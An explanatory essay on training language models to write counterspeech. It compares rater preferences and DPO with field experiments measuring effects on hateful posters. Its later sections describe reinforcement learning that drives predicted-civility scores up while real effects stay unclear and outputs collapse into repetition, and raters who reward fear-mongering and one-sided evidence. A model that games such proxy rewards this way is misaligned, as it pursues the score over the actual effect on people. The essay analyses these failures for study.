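# When the judged quality of a reply diverges from its effect on the people who receive it

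## What raters judge and what field experiments measure

Counterspeech is a message that challenges hateful or abusive speech without removing it, usually a public reply to the post. Campaign groups and volunteers have long written these replies by hand, and language models can now write them in large numbers. Developers often train models to produce text that human or machine judges prefer. Social scientists have run field experiments in which they reply to real hateful posts and track what the posters do next. The judges' scores for a reply may not match its measured effect on the poster, which makes it hard to choose a training target for a model that writes counterspeech.

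*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) includes a reply that the language model Llama 3 wrote to a post on Twitter (now X). The post begins "Why do the muslims in the comm hate Christians so much?" and complains that Muslims only offer support when it benefits them. The reply acknowledges that the user may feel frustrated, says it is unfair to generalise about a whole community, and ends "Let's focus on building bridges, not stereotypes." Other users in the experiment received a stock message that would fit any hateful post. One of these messages opens "The internet has a long memory" and advises the reader to think about how a post might harm them later.

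Most raters would probably prefer the first reply, because it answers what the person wrote and gives a reason. This is a guess, because Bär and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the replies for quality. They surveyed 500 people, but only about whether human-written and machine-written warnings were recognisable as warnings. In the field, only generic warnings, one of the four kinds of message they tested, produced a statistically clear drop in later hateful posts. Which of the two replies should training reinforce?

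### Counterspeech and the people it reaches

Researchers define counterspeech slightly differently. In *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, a review of 90 papers, Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) reserve the word for non-aggressive replies. In *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026) include any direct response that tries to undermine hate speech, and their examples include sarcasm and insults. The difference matters little here because the field experiments used civil messages.

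Six strategies come up repeatedly. Most of the wordings in the table come from two Twitter experiments, reported in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) and *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025).

| Strategy | What the reply does | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
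| Empathy | Reminds the author that the words hurt people | "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this" | Hangartner and colleagues |
| Perspective-taking | Asks the author to imagine being the target, or to recall being attacked | "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" | Gennaro and colleagues |
| Warning of consequences | Points to what the post could cost its author | "remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too" | Hangartner and colleagues |
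| Disapproval | Tells the author that the post breaks a norm | "you shouldn't use language like this" | Gennaro and colleagues |
| Humour | Tries to defuse the exchange | A picture of an animal getting in the way, with the caption "Please stop tweeting" | Hangartner and colleagues |
| Factual rebuttal | Disputes the claim with evidence | A link to studies showing that migrants pay in more than they take out | Chung and colleagues |

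The labels are less precise than they look in a table. Gennaro and colleagues describe the empathy messages of the 2021 experiment as "perspective-getting", by which they mean passing on what a member of the targeted group has gone through. Two experiments can also use the label "warning" for different messages. The 2021 warnings mentioned friends and family, whereas those that Bär and colleagues sent also mentioned job prospects and legal action.

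A public reply has up to three kinds of recipient: the hateful post's author, members of the group under attack, and bystanders who read the thread. A reply can affect one of them and not the others. "Refugees are welcome here", Obermaier and colleagues' example of a supportive message, may comfort a refugee but have no effect on the post's author. Most field evidence concerns the post's author. Gennaro and colleagues also counted the likes and retweets that bystanders gave the hateful post, and *Echoes of Norms* (2026) studies how counterspeech bots influence bystanders, using 27 hateful entries from a Chinese corpus. None of the three Twitter experiments measured effects on members of the attacked group.

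### How raters score a reply

Judged quality is the score or preference that a rater gives a reply when the rater is not the person the reply is meant to influence. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, for example, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit under 36 set-ups, and asked crowdworkers to score a sample of replies from seven of those set-ups. Some workers saw only the comment and the reply, while others also saw the background the model had used, such as the earlier conversation or the commenter's past comments. The workers rated each reply on a five-point scale for relevance, adequacy, truthfulness, how artificial it seemed, and persuasiveness.

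The persuasiveness score came from asking crowdworkers how likely the reply was to bring the comment's author back in a more civil manner, and how likely it was to steer the wider conversation back to civility. Cima and colleagues call this *perceived* persuasiveness, an accurate term because the crowdworkers were guessing how a stranger would react. Nobody sent the replies to the people who had written the comments.

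With a stricter rubric, raters have to imagine less. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*, labelled 4,214 pairs of hateful post and reply for clarity, evidence, emotional appeal, rebuttal, audience adaptation and fairness. A reply with several pieces of supporting information gets three points for evidence, and a reply with none gets one. Under their guidelines, the tailored reply in the opening example would score higher than the stock warning, because only the tailored reply contains a rebuttal and because a "slightly generic" reply loses a point for clarity. Damo and colleagues call their measure "effectiveness", though they acknowledge that they have not yet checked it against human users.

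In pairwise choice, a rater sees two replies to the same post and picks the better one. People find this easier than writing a model answer themselves, and preference training mostly uses comparisons of this kind.

The rater can also be another language model. A developer gives it the post, the reply and a rubric, and asks for a score or a choice. Damo and colleagues cite one such framework for counterspeech, which Jones and colleagues built in 2024 from the guidelines of non-governmental organisations. Its judgements agree closely with those of humans, which is good evidence that the model can stand in for human raters but no evidence that either can predict what a recipient will do.

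### How a field experiment measures an effect

A reply's effect on a person is the difference between what they did after receiving it and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect across a group. Bär and colleagues searched Twitter for hateful posts, checked them by hand, and randomly assigned each poster to receive a tailored empathy reply, a tailored warning, a generic empathy reply, a generic warning, or no reply. Their analysis covers 2,664 users. Because assignment was random, the groups should have been alike on average beforehand, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the replies.

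About 7% of users in the control group, who received no reply, still deleted their hateful post. Without that group, a researcher would have credited counterspeech with deletions that would have happened anyway.

Deletion is the simplest outcome to record. Bär and colleagues checked two weeks later whether each post still existed, and used a second Twitter service to confirm that the user had deleted it rather than gone private or been suspended. Later hate is harder to measure. Bär and colleagues collected up to 100 posts per user from the two weeks after the reply and counted those that a classifier (a model that labels a post hateful or not) marked as hateful. Gennaro and colleagues followed users for four weeks, and counted a post only if it contained a word from their list and Google's Perspective tool gave it at least a 50% probability of severe toxicity. Classifiers make mistakes in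 both the treated and control groups, so the errors tend to obscure a real difference more than create a false one.

Some people slip through between assignment and treatment. In the experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, 74 of the 1,350 users deleted their tweet after the researchers had checked it but before any reply could go out. It would be tempting to drop such users from the treated groups, since they never got a message. They are also the users quickest to regret a post, and dropping them from the treated groups while keeping their counterparts in the control group would make the groups unlike each other. So Hangartner and colleagues compared people by the group that chance had put them in:

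$$\text{intention-to-treat effect} = \text{mean outcome of those assigned a message} - \text{mean outcome of those assigned none}$$

The average includes people who never saw the message, so it may understate the effect of reading it. Gennaro and colleagues instead checked for early deletions in both the treatment and control groups and removed early deleters from both.

Because outcomes come in different units, researchers often divide an effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), which measures how much users typically differ. Hangartner and colleagues estimated that empathy reduced later xenophobic tweets by 0.10 SD, or 1.3 tweets per user over four weeks, so one SD was about 13 tweets. In a sample where users differ less, 0.10 SD would be fewer tweets.

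A rater can score a single reply, but the tailored arms of the experiment by Bär and colleagues measure only the average effect of a way of writing replies, because each user got their own text. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of the effect of the particular reply about building bridges.

### From preferences to a trained model

Preference optimisation trains a model to make the replies that judges prefer more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between two other methods that developers use after a model's initial training. One uses examples to teach the model to follow instructions, and the other rewards it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A reply to a hateful post can't be checked against a correct answer, so ratings are the natural choice.

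The procedure starts from a model that already follows instructions. For each of many hateful posts $x$, the model writes two replies and a judge picks one. The chosen reply is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$.

The next step is an assumption about where such choices come from. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every reply has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge picks one reply over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

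$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the judge picks each half the time. The judge picks the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time if the gap is one point and 88% of the time if it is two.

Developers can then fit a reward model, which is a second network that estimates the hidden scores. Its training loss is small when it gives the chosen reply a higher score than the rejected one:

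$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the collected pairs and $\phi$ is the network's adjustable numbers. In the classic method, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies with high scores. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it close to the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

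Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the starting model gives to reply $y$. The model that best trades off score against penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

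$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, because it is the same for both replies to a post. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply directly to the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, which now supplies the scores itself. A reply's score $s(y)$ depends on how much likelier the model has become to write it:

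$$s(y) = \beta\,\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts these scores where the reward model's scores stood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose a judge prefers the bridge-building reply to the stock warning, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on this pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the bridge-building reply and halves that of the warning, the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, and Rafailov and colleagues show that updates are strongest on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

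People who post hate on Twitter are presumably also underrepresented among the raters. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out that conventional DPO treats all annotators as having the same preferences, which biases the model towards the majority.

### The quantity missing from the loss

Let $Y$ be something a recipient does later, say the number of hateful posts they write in the next two weeks. $Y(y)$ is that number if they receive reply $y$, and $Y(\text{no reply})$ is the number if they receive nothing. The effect of the reply, averaged over recipients, is

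$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(y) - Y(\text{no reply})\,\big]$$

A negative value means less hate. A field experiment estimates this quantity, at least for a kind of reply.

The DPO loss depends on the post $x$, the two texts $y_w$ and $y_l$, the probabilities of those texts under two models, and a constant $\beta$ that the developer sets. Neither this loss nor the reward model's loss includes $Y$. If judges made exactly the same choices in two worlds, but the preferred replies halved later hate in one and doubled it in the other, the training data, every update and the finished model would be identical.

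A reply's effect on the people who receive it can influence DPO training only through the labels. If judges reliably preferred the reply with the better effect, training on their choices would also improve effects. A developer could also replace the judges with experimental results, letting $y_w$ be the kind of reply that did better, without changing the formula. The gap between judged quality and effect therefore comes from how people decide which reply won, not from DPO itself.

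Even perfect judgments between pairs of replies would not show whether any reply is better than none. Adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a post changes none of the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best model either. The scores therefore have no zero point, but a reply's effect is defined by comparison with no reply. If every candidate reply would make the post's author angrier, training would still raise the probability of the least bad one. A developer could add "no reply" to the options that judges compare, but the standard method compares only written replies.

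People who accept all of this still disagree about what developers should train models on. Some favour continuing with raters' approval, while others favour what recipients do next. A third group would pursue measured effects only within limits on the means, so that a reply that works by deceiving or frightening someone does not count as a success. They disagree about how well ratings predict effects, whether anyone can measure effects on enough people for training, whose behaviour counts when authors, targets and bystanders react differently, and whether it matters how a reply gets its result.

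## The case for training on raters' approval

Few people who build counterspeech systems argue in print for training on raters' approval. They mostly do it because ratings are the data they have. Damo and colleagues complain that evaluations tend to check whether a reply is coherent, relevant and inoffensive, and assume that a well-formed reply will also be effective. Anyone who wants the case for approval has to piece it together from what builders do and the reasons they give in passing.

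The case for training on raters' approval is most convincing when its supporters don't claim that approval predicts behaviour. A public reply to a hateful post should be true, civil and fair to the people under attack, and a careful reader can judge those things from the text. The reply's effect on what the post's author does next is only one of several consequences, and it is hard to measure. Similarly, a newspaper prints a correction because the first version was wrong, whether or not any reader changes their mind.

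On this view, a developer would collect careful readers' judgements and train on them. Existing systems do something looser.

### Preference training in practice

Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, describe a system for writing counterspeech in English, Basque, Italian and Spanish. They built it for a shared task, a competition in which research teams work from the same data. For each language, the organisers supplied 396 examples for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Each example consisted of a hateful post, a reference reply and five sentences of background knowledge.

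Wadhwa and colleagues first taught two versions of Llama 3 to imitate the reference replies. One was the base model, which only continues text, and the other was the instruct model, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They then ran DPO on both, always with the reference reply as the preferred one. Because the dataset had only one reply per post, they asked GPT-4o to write the rejected replies, each one or two sentences supporting the hateful post. After 80 passes through these pairs, the base model had improved somewhat on the validation data, but the instruct model had started to get worse, so they kept only the base model's DPO version.

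Wadhwa and colleagues say that this aligns the model with human preferences, but no rater compared the two texts. The labels are surely right, since almost anyone would prefer a rebuttal to an endorsement of the hate, but they carry little information. Pairs like these teach a model to oppose hate, which it can mostly do already if it has trained on hundreds of rebuttals. They teach it very little about which of two decent replies is better. The researchers acknowledge that their simple prompt limited the variety of the rejected replies.

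The judge was a machine too. JudgeLM, a language model that compares replies in pairs, gave these scores, where higher is better:

| Language | Base model, imitation only | Instruct model, imitation only | Base model, imitation then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 | 990.0 | 1,191.0 |
| Basque | 1,107.5 | 1,158.0 | 1,145.0 |
| Italian | 830.0 | 905.5 | 1,004.0 |
| Spanish | 894.5 | 845.0 | 873.0 |

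The DPO model got the best JudgeLM scores only in English and Italian, although Wadhwa and colleagues write that it did best on every metric. A fairer test of DPO compares the first and last columns, which share a starting model. In that comparison, the score rose by 23% in English, 21% in Italian and 3% in Basque, and fell by 2% in Spanish. The DPO replies were also 19% to 41% longer, which may explain part of the higher scores, although the Spanish replies got longer too and their score dropped.

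Hengle, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation*, used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgements, nine months before Wadhwa and colleagues claimed to be the first to try such methods on counterspeech. Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty (2025), in *Counterspeech the ultimate shield!*, trained a later system, HiPPrO, to write replies with a chosen strategy and emotion. They then treated its own output as the rejected reply and the dataset's reply as the preferred one, using odds-ratio preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. This comparison is finer because both texts in a pair are attempts at counterspeech, so the model can learn something about quality. The method still assumes that the dataset's reply is better every time, and again no rater chose between them.

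In both systems trained on pairs, "preference" means resembling what the dataset's writers wrote. That could be a good standard if the writers were experts, but the argument calls for readers' considered approval instead.

### What 30 expert raters preferred

Human approval plays a larger part in the evaluation of FIRE, the system presented in *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026). FIRE uses two copies of a small language model. One sorts the hateful post into one of five categories, such as stereotype or conspiracy theory, and searches the web for evidence if the post makes a factual claim. The other writes the reply.

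Nath and colleagues recruited 30 expert annotators to rank replies from four systems. The annotators strongly preferred FIRE's replies to those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on counterspeech. They chose FIRE's reply 91% of the time for making sense on its own, 89% for fluency, 86% for relevance to the post and 93% for the strength of its argument. If the two systems were equally good, these figures would be near 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they correspond to score gaps of about 1.8 to 2.6 points.

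One of their examples shows what the raters may have been responding to. The Llama model replied to the claim that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society by saying that Muslims are a diverse group and that integration varies across countries. FIRE named Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, as a counterexample. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all Muslims, while the Llama reply partly concedes the claim.

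The win rates aren't evidence that training on approval works, because nobody trained FIRE on approval. Its language models are off the shelf, and Nath and colleagues trained only a small component that finds similar past examples. FIRE also beat HiPPrO and the system by Hengle and colleagues, which were both trained on preferences, in at least 94% of comparisons on every criterion. That isn't evidence against preference training, because FIRE could search the web and HiPPrO runs on FLAN-T5, a language model from 2022.

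The win rates also do not show how people who post hate would react to the replies. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that they measured immediate quality, not the longer-term effect on a conversation, including the risk of escalation. And because a win rate only compares two replies, it does not show whether either is better than not replying.

Another problem is that the instructions gave raters a model of an effective argument that contained the sentence "We should focus on building bridges between different communities." Raters who have just read that bridge-building is effective will presumably score it as effective, so their scores partly repeat what the researchers already believed. But the Llama 3 reply that Bär and colleagues sent ended in almost the same way, and such tailored replies produced no statistically clear drop in later hate. The two studies used different replies and different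 people, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Ratings are cheap and cover every reply

A developer can get a rating for any reply within seconds, including one that nobody has sent. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing replies to 20 pro-Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine. Large-scale human rating was infeasible, so language models impersonated 18 real pro-Russian users of X, scored each draft from 0 to 100 and explained what was good and bad about it. Another model used the comments to rewrite the instructions for the next draft. With 60 reply-writers and up to 25 rounds each, the process could collect up to 27,000 sets of scores, while the field experiment by Bär and colleagues covered 2,664 people.

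Ratings can also assess replies that nobody should send. In *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*, Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026) asked 54 crowdworkers to judge replies from six small models. The crowdworkers judged that 37% of replies from the smallest model (135 million parameters) supported the hate speech, compared with 0.4% for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters). Choosing between those two models doesn't require a field experiment, which would mean sending people more hate. Even a developer who cares only about effects therefore needs ratings to filter out such replies.

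I think this is the most secure argument for ratings, but it supports less than it seems to. A filter has to separate terrible replies from decent ones, while preference training asks raters to rank the decent ones, where they agree less and the link to any effect is less obvious. Muhammad and colleagues say that their results concern perceived quality, not persuasive impact in the real world.

### Ratings can capture truth and civility

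Suppose one reply contains an invented statistic, and the person who receives it stops posting hate. Another reply humiliates its recipient into silence. A field experiment that counts hateful posts would record both replies as successes, but a rater can mark both down.

Developers can also tell raters, or models, exactly what to value. In one set-up from *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), for example, GPT-4o mini receives a charity's guidelines for writing counterspeech and may draw facts only from an article by that charity. The same guidelines could serve as a rubric for raters. Developers can add automatic checks for truth. Nath and colleagues scored whether evidence supported the claims in each reply, and FIRE's score fell from 0.97 to 0.83 when they removed its web search.

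However, a rating reflects whether a reply is true only if the rater checks. Wadhwa and colleagues use one exchange to show the benefits of DPO. A post had lumped Islam together with ISIS and called all Muslims criminals. Before DPO, the model replied that a violent minority does not make all Muslims guilty. After DPO, it replied that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims." The background sentences included the religious judgement that ISIS are not *true* Muslims, which the model turned into a claim about who belongs to the group. That claim is at best misleading, and a hostile reader would attack it. Wadhwa and colleagues rate this reply above the earlier one because it makes more use of the background material.

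Raters also judge replies by whatever criterion they are given. Before building their machine judges, Kronfeld and colleagues had five politics students compare 390 replies written with different rhetorical techniques. When asked which reply evoked stronger emotions, the students favoured fear mongering in an empathic style. When asked which was likelier to be shared, they favoured card stacking, which means presenting only the evidence that suits one side. A model trained to win the raters' approval on these questions would learn to frighten people and present one-sided evidence.

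Even the word "fairness" in a rubric needs checking. Damo and colleagues give top marks for fairness to a reply that is respectful, contains no swearing and does not attack the hateful post's author. These criteria measure civility towards the author, so a polite reply that misdescribed the group under attack could still get full marks.

So approval has this advantage only when it comes from informed raters who have time to check facts and a rubric that lists what matters. Developers can also use these ratings to rule out replies while training on something else.

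### A reply may be worth making if its target never changes

Some organisations that deal with online abuse aren't trying to reform the abuser. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, held focus groups with five charities that work on online gender-based violence. One suggested that a single reply could shut down the perpetrator, point the target to support and educate bystanders. It also noted that some charities have strict policies against engaging perpetrators. By these organisations' standards, a reply doesn't fail just because it leaves the perpetrator unmoved.

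This is a good objection to using the author's later posts as the only training target, but it does less to support training on raters' approval. Comforting the person attacked and educating bystanders are also effects, and researchers could measure them. Only the newspaper-correction version of the argument, which holds that answering a falsehood is right whatever anyone does next, supports judging the text alone. Few people would hold that version without limit, because most of us would want the model to say something else if a truthful reply reliably brought more abuse on the person it defended.

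It also matters that the raters usually aren't the hateful post's author and often aren't members of the group it attacks. Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 computer-science studies of counterspeech and found 26 in which the researchers or other academics had annotated or evaluated the replies. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the six people who labelled their dataset did not necessarily share the experiences of all the communities it covers.

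Whether raters belong to the group a reply is meant to help hardly matters when they are checking a statistic, but it matters a lot when they are judging whether the reply would comfort a Muslim woman who has just read abuse about herself. The obvious remedy is to ask Muslim women. Damo and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation, by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, that considered comfort for targets. But when the rater is someone the reply is meant to help, her answer is closer to a measurement of the reply's effect on her than to a guess about a stranger.

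Finding raters who resemble the person who wrote the hateful post is harder. Kronfeld and colleagues tried to do this with machine impersonators, on the theory that a reply that scores well with a hostile audience should also work on a milder one. They tested how closely the impersonators matched the real accounts, but a model could imitate how someone tweets and still wrongly predict how that person would react to a rebuttal.

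Even well-chosen raters may lack the facts they need. Two of the charities wanted to know how many followers a perpetrator had before deciding how to reply. They favoured sarcasm or shaming for someone with a huge audience, and a gentler reply for a young person at risk of radicalisation. Dinkar and colleagues found that existing datasets lack this information, so a rater who sees only a post and a reply can't apply the charities' advice.

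### Field effects are small and noisy

Suppose two replies differ by 0.10 SD, the size of the empathy effect that Hangartner and colleagues found. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher needs about 1,570 users per reply, or 3,140 in all. Labelling the 396 English pairs in the Northeastern dataset this way would take about 1.2 million people who post hate. If the replies in each pair differed by half as much, it would take four times as many people.

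An advocate of ratings can also argue that if all civil replies have roughly the same small effect, a developer gains almost nothing by choosing among them on effect, and may as well choose the truest and kindest. This seems right to me if the premise holds. Bär and colleagues found a clear result for one kind of reply and unclear results for the others, which is weak evidence that the kinds differ.

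The calculation also sets a stricter standard than training requires. A developer doesn't need certainty about each pair, because training averages over many pairs and can tolerate some wrong labels. The developer can compare two kinds of reply in an experiment and apply the result to thousands of pairs, though the experiment wouldn't measure differences between replies of the same kind. And small effects can add up when messages cost almost nothing to send. A reduction of 1.3 xenophobic tweets per person would mean 130,000 fewer across 100,000 people, if the effect held at that scale.

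A larger experiment reduces random noise, but collecting more ratings doesn't correct raters who consistently favour the wrong reply. Small effects are a reason to prefer ratings only if the raters' errors are smaller than the experiment's, which depends on how well ratings track effects.

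## The case for training on what recipients do next

People usually reply to hate because they want less of it. If that is the purpose, a developer should train a model on whether its replies reduce hate. A third party's judgment of a reply matters only as far as it predicts whether the reply will do so.

*Hate Cannot Drive out Hate* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2023) describes a Reddit exchange in which one user called a feminist movement a hate group. Another answered "Come on man, most feminists are ok" and questioned the strong wording. The next post accused the replier of lying and added a misogynistic slur. A rater who saw only the first two posts would have had little reason to give the reply a low score. Yu and colleagues argue that a reply that leads to more incivility is counterproductive, however polished it is.

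Asking people how they would react to a reply may not reveal its effect either. Bär and colleagues criticise earlier work on machine-written counterspeech for relying on surveys, because people who say they are willing to behave civilly may not do so. They cite a 2023 review by Koole and colleagues on this intention–behaviour gap. Someone filling in a survey is probably calm and can easily promise to be civil, but on Twitter the same person may be in the middle of an argument with followers watching.

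Preference training only compares replies, so if surveys exaggerated people's civility by the same amount after every reply, the better reply would still rank higher. The gap between surveys and behaviour matters when the exaggeration is larger for some replies than for others. That is plausible for gentle appeals to empathy, which are awkward to reject in front of a researcher, but Bär and colleagues offer no evidence of it. Most ratings of counterspeech are even further from behaviour than these surveys, because they don't ask people about themselves.

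### Two outcomes and the classifiers that predict them

*Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (Hong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to train a counterspeech model on what follows a reply, and it uses two outcomes.

One is the incivility of the conversation after the reply. Hong and colleagues took their measure from Yu and colleagues, who count each user's uncivil comments ($u_i$) and civil comments ($c_i$) after a reply $r$:

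$$S(r) = \alpha \sum_i \sqrt{u_i} \;-\; (1-\alpha) \sum_i \sqrt{c_i}$$

Because of the square roots, comments from several people count for more than the same number from one person. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the value in both studies, five uncivil comments from one user score about 1.8, while one each from five users score 4. It takes civil comments from four different people to cancel one uncivil comment. If nobody responds, the score is zero, which is worse than the score for one polite comment.

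The other outcome is what the person who posted the hateful comment does next in the thread. That person can stay away, return with more hate, or return without it. Hong and colleagues treat a non-hateful return as the best result because it suggests that the reply changed the person's behaviour.

Nobody can observe either outcome for a reply a model has just written, so Hong and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict them. They gathered hateful comments from 39 Reddit communities, the counterspeech other users had posted, and the comments that followed. Each classifier takes a hateful comment and a reply as input. One predicts whether incivility will be low, medium or high, and the other predicts what the person who posted the hateful comment will do.

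Neither classifier is accurate. The incivility classifier chose the right level for 48% of test conversations, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 49%. The other classifier was right about 51% of the time, against 49% for always predicting a non-hateful return. Hong and colleagues defend the classifiers by citing an earlier study by Yu and colleagues, in which models had the easier task of telling replies that led to high incivility from replies that led to low incivility. Those models scored between 0.66 and 0.75 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Yu and colleagues also found that the task gets easier as the replies get more extreme, so these scores may overstate how well a classifier would choose between two ordinary replies.

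### Steering a model towards predicted outcomes

Hong and colleagues tried four ways of getting Llama 2 to write replies with better outcomes.

The simplest method was to ask the model for the desired outcome in the prompt. One prompt requested a reply that "could lead to low incivility in the follow-up conversations", and another requested one that would bring the author back to engage constructively. This method uses no classifier and relies on whatever the model has already learned about arguments online.

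"Generate and select" left the language model unchanged. The model wrote five or ten replies to each comment, and a classifier picked the one it rated most likely to have the desired outcome.

The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate Reddit replies that were followed by civil conversation or by the hateful commenter returning without further hate. They also fine-tuned versions on existing counterspeech collections, including CONAN, which contains replies written by experts at non-governmental organisations.

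In reinforcement learning, the classifier replaced the reward model. A reply earned 2 points if the classifier predicted low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high. In the version that targeted the author, a reply earned 2 points for a non-hateful return, 1 for no return and 0 for a hateful return. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

Hong and colleagues tested the methods on 2,843 hateful comments paired with replies. Two graduate assistants also judged 50 replies from each of three of the methods on whether they seemed likely to stop hate and encourage constructive conversation.

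| Source of the replies | Predicted low incivility | Predicted non-hateful return | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | 18% | – |
| Prompt asking for civility | 54% | 49% | – |
| Prompt asking for constructive return | 44% | 45% | – |
| Civility prompt, best of ten | 86% | 55% | 54% |
| Return prompt, best of ten | 50% | 86% | – |
| Fine-tuning on replies followed by civil conversation | 18% | 35% | – |
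| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 48% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning for civility | 77% | 71% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning for return | 67% | 62% | – |
| Crowdworkers' replies, for comparison | 27% | 37% | – |

The first two columns of figures are predictions. Hong and colleagues didn't send these replies to anyone, because they considered that difficult and arguably unethical. They scored the replies with the same classifiers they had used to select replies and provide rewards, so the high figures for those methods show that the optimisation worked but are very weak evidence of how people would respond.

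The classifier's error rates suggest that the real gain is much smaller than the measured one. Of the test replies it labelled "low incivility", only 32% led to low incivility. The reported averages imply that about a quarter of all test conversations were in that class, so the label makes a civil outcome only slightly more likely. If the same error rates held for machine-written replies, the jump from 23% to 77% under reinforcement learning would raise the share of conversations that are actually civil by only four or five percentage points. Even that estimate is probably too high, because the classifier was trained on replies by Reddit users and then applied to a chatbot's.

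The fine-tuning results also suggest that the classifier is responding to style. Replies from the model fine-tuned on replies that had preceded civil conversations scored lower on predicted civility than replies from the plain prompt. Fine-tuning may have taught the model little, or the classifier may give higher scores to a chatbot's even tone than to the way people write on Reddit.

Judged quality and predicted outcome also rank the methods differently. The best-of-ten replies scored highest on predicted civility, but the assistants rated them lowest and often found essays, letters or scripts for several speakers where a short comment belonged. The CONAN model's rankings were the reverse. The assistants' ratings are imprecise, because there were only 50 replies per method and initial agreement on effectiveness was only 64%. A developer cannot determine from either set of figures which method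 works, because no recipient took part.

Reinforcement learning went wrong more obviously when Hong and colleagues started from a model they had already fine-tuned on crowdworkers' replies. When they rewarded it for predicted civility, its replies used only words found in the crowdworkers' replies, and their measured variety rounded to zero. The model had apparently settled on much the same reply for every comment. The version rewarded for return was almost as repetitive, yet it raised predicted non-hateful returns to 57% and earned the highest automatic score for text quality of any method. A developer who looked only at predicted outcomes and text quality would have missed this repetition. Still, the stock warnings sent by Bär and colleagues show that repetition alone doesn't make a reply useless.

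### Forecasting the author's reaction

Better classifiers would help, and the same research group has worked on them. *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (2024) adds prosocial behaviour to the measure of how a conversation turns out. *Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the person who wrote the hateful comment.

Song and colleagues assembled 5,723 pairs of hateful comment and counterspeech from 42 Reddit communities. Classifiers identified the hate and the counterspeech, and their labels agreed well with hand checks of 200 samples of each. The person who posted the hateful comment did not return in 33% of cases, returned with hate in 20% and returned without hate in 47%. The study has no comparison group of hateful comments that nobody challenged, so the 47% can't be read as a success rate for counterspeech.

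The best model from Song and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.77 across the three reactions, compared with 0.31 for always guessing the most common one. It was a version of BERT, a small language model that predates today's chatbots, with extra training on related tasks such as spotting personal attacks. Llama 3.1, at 8 billion parameters, scored 0.33 when prompted to predict what the author would do, and 0.46 after fine-tuning. Llama's low scores are a poor sign for the prompting method, which relies on a model's ability to tell which replies calm people down, although far stronger models now exist.

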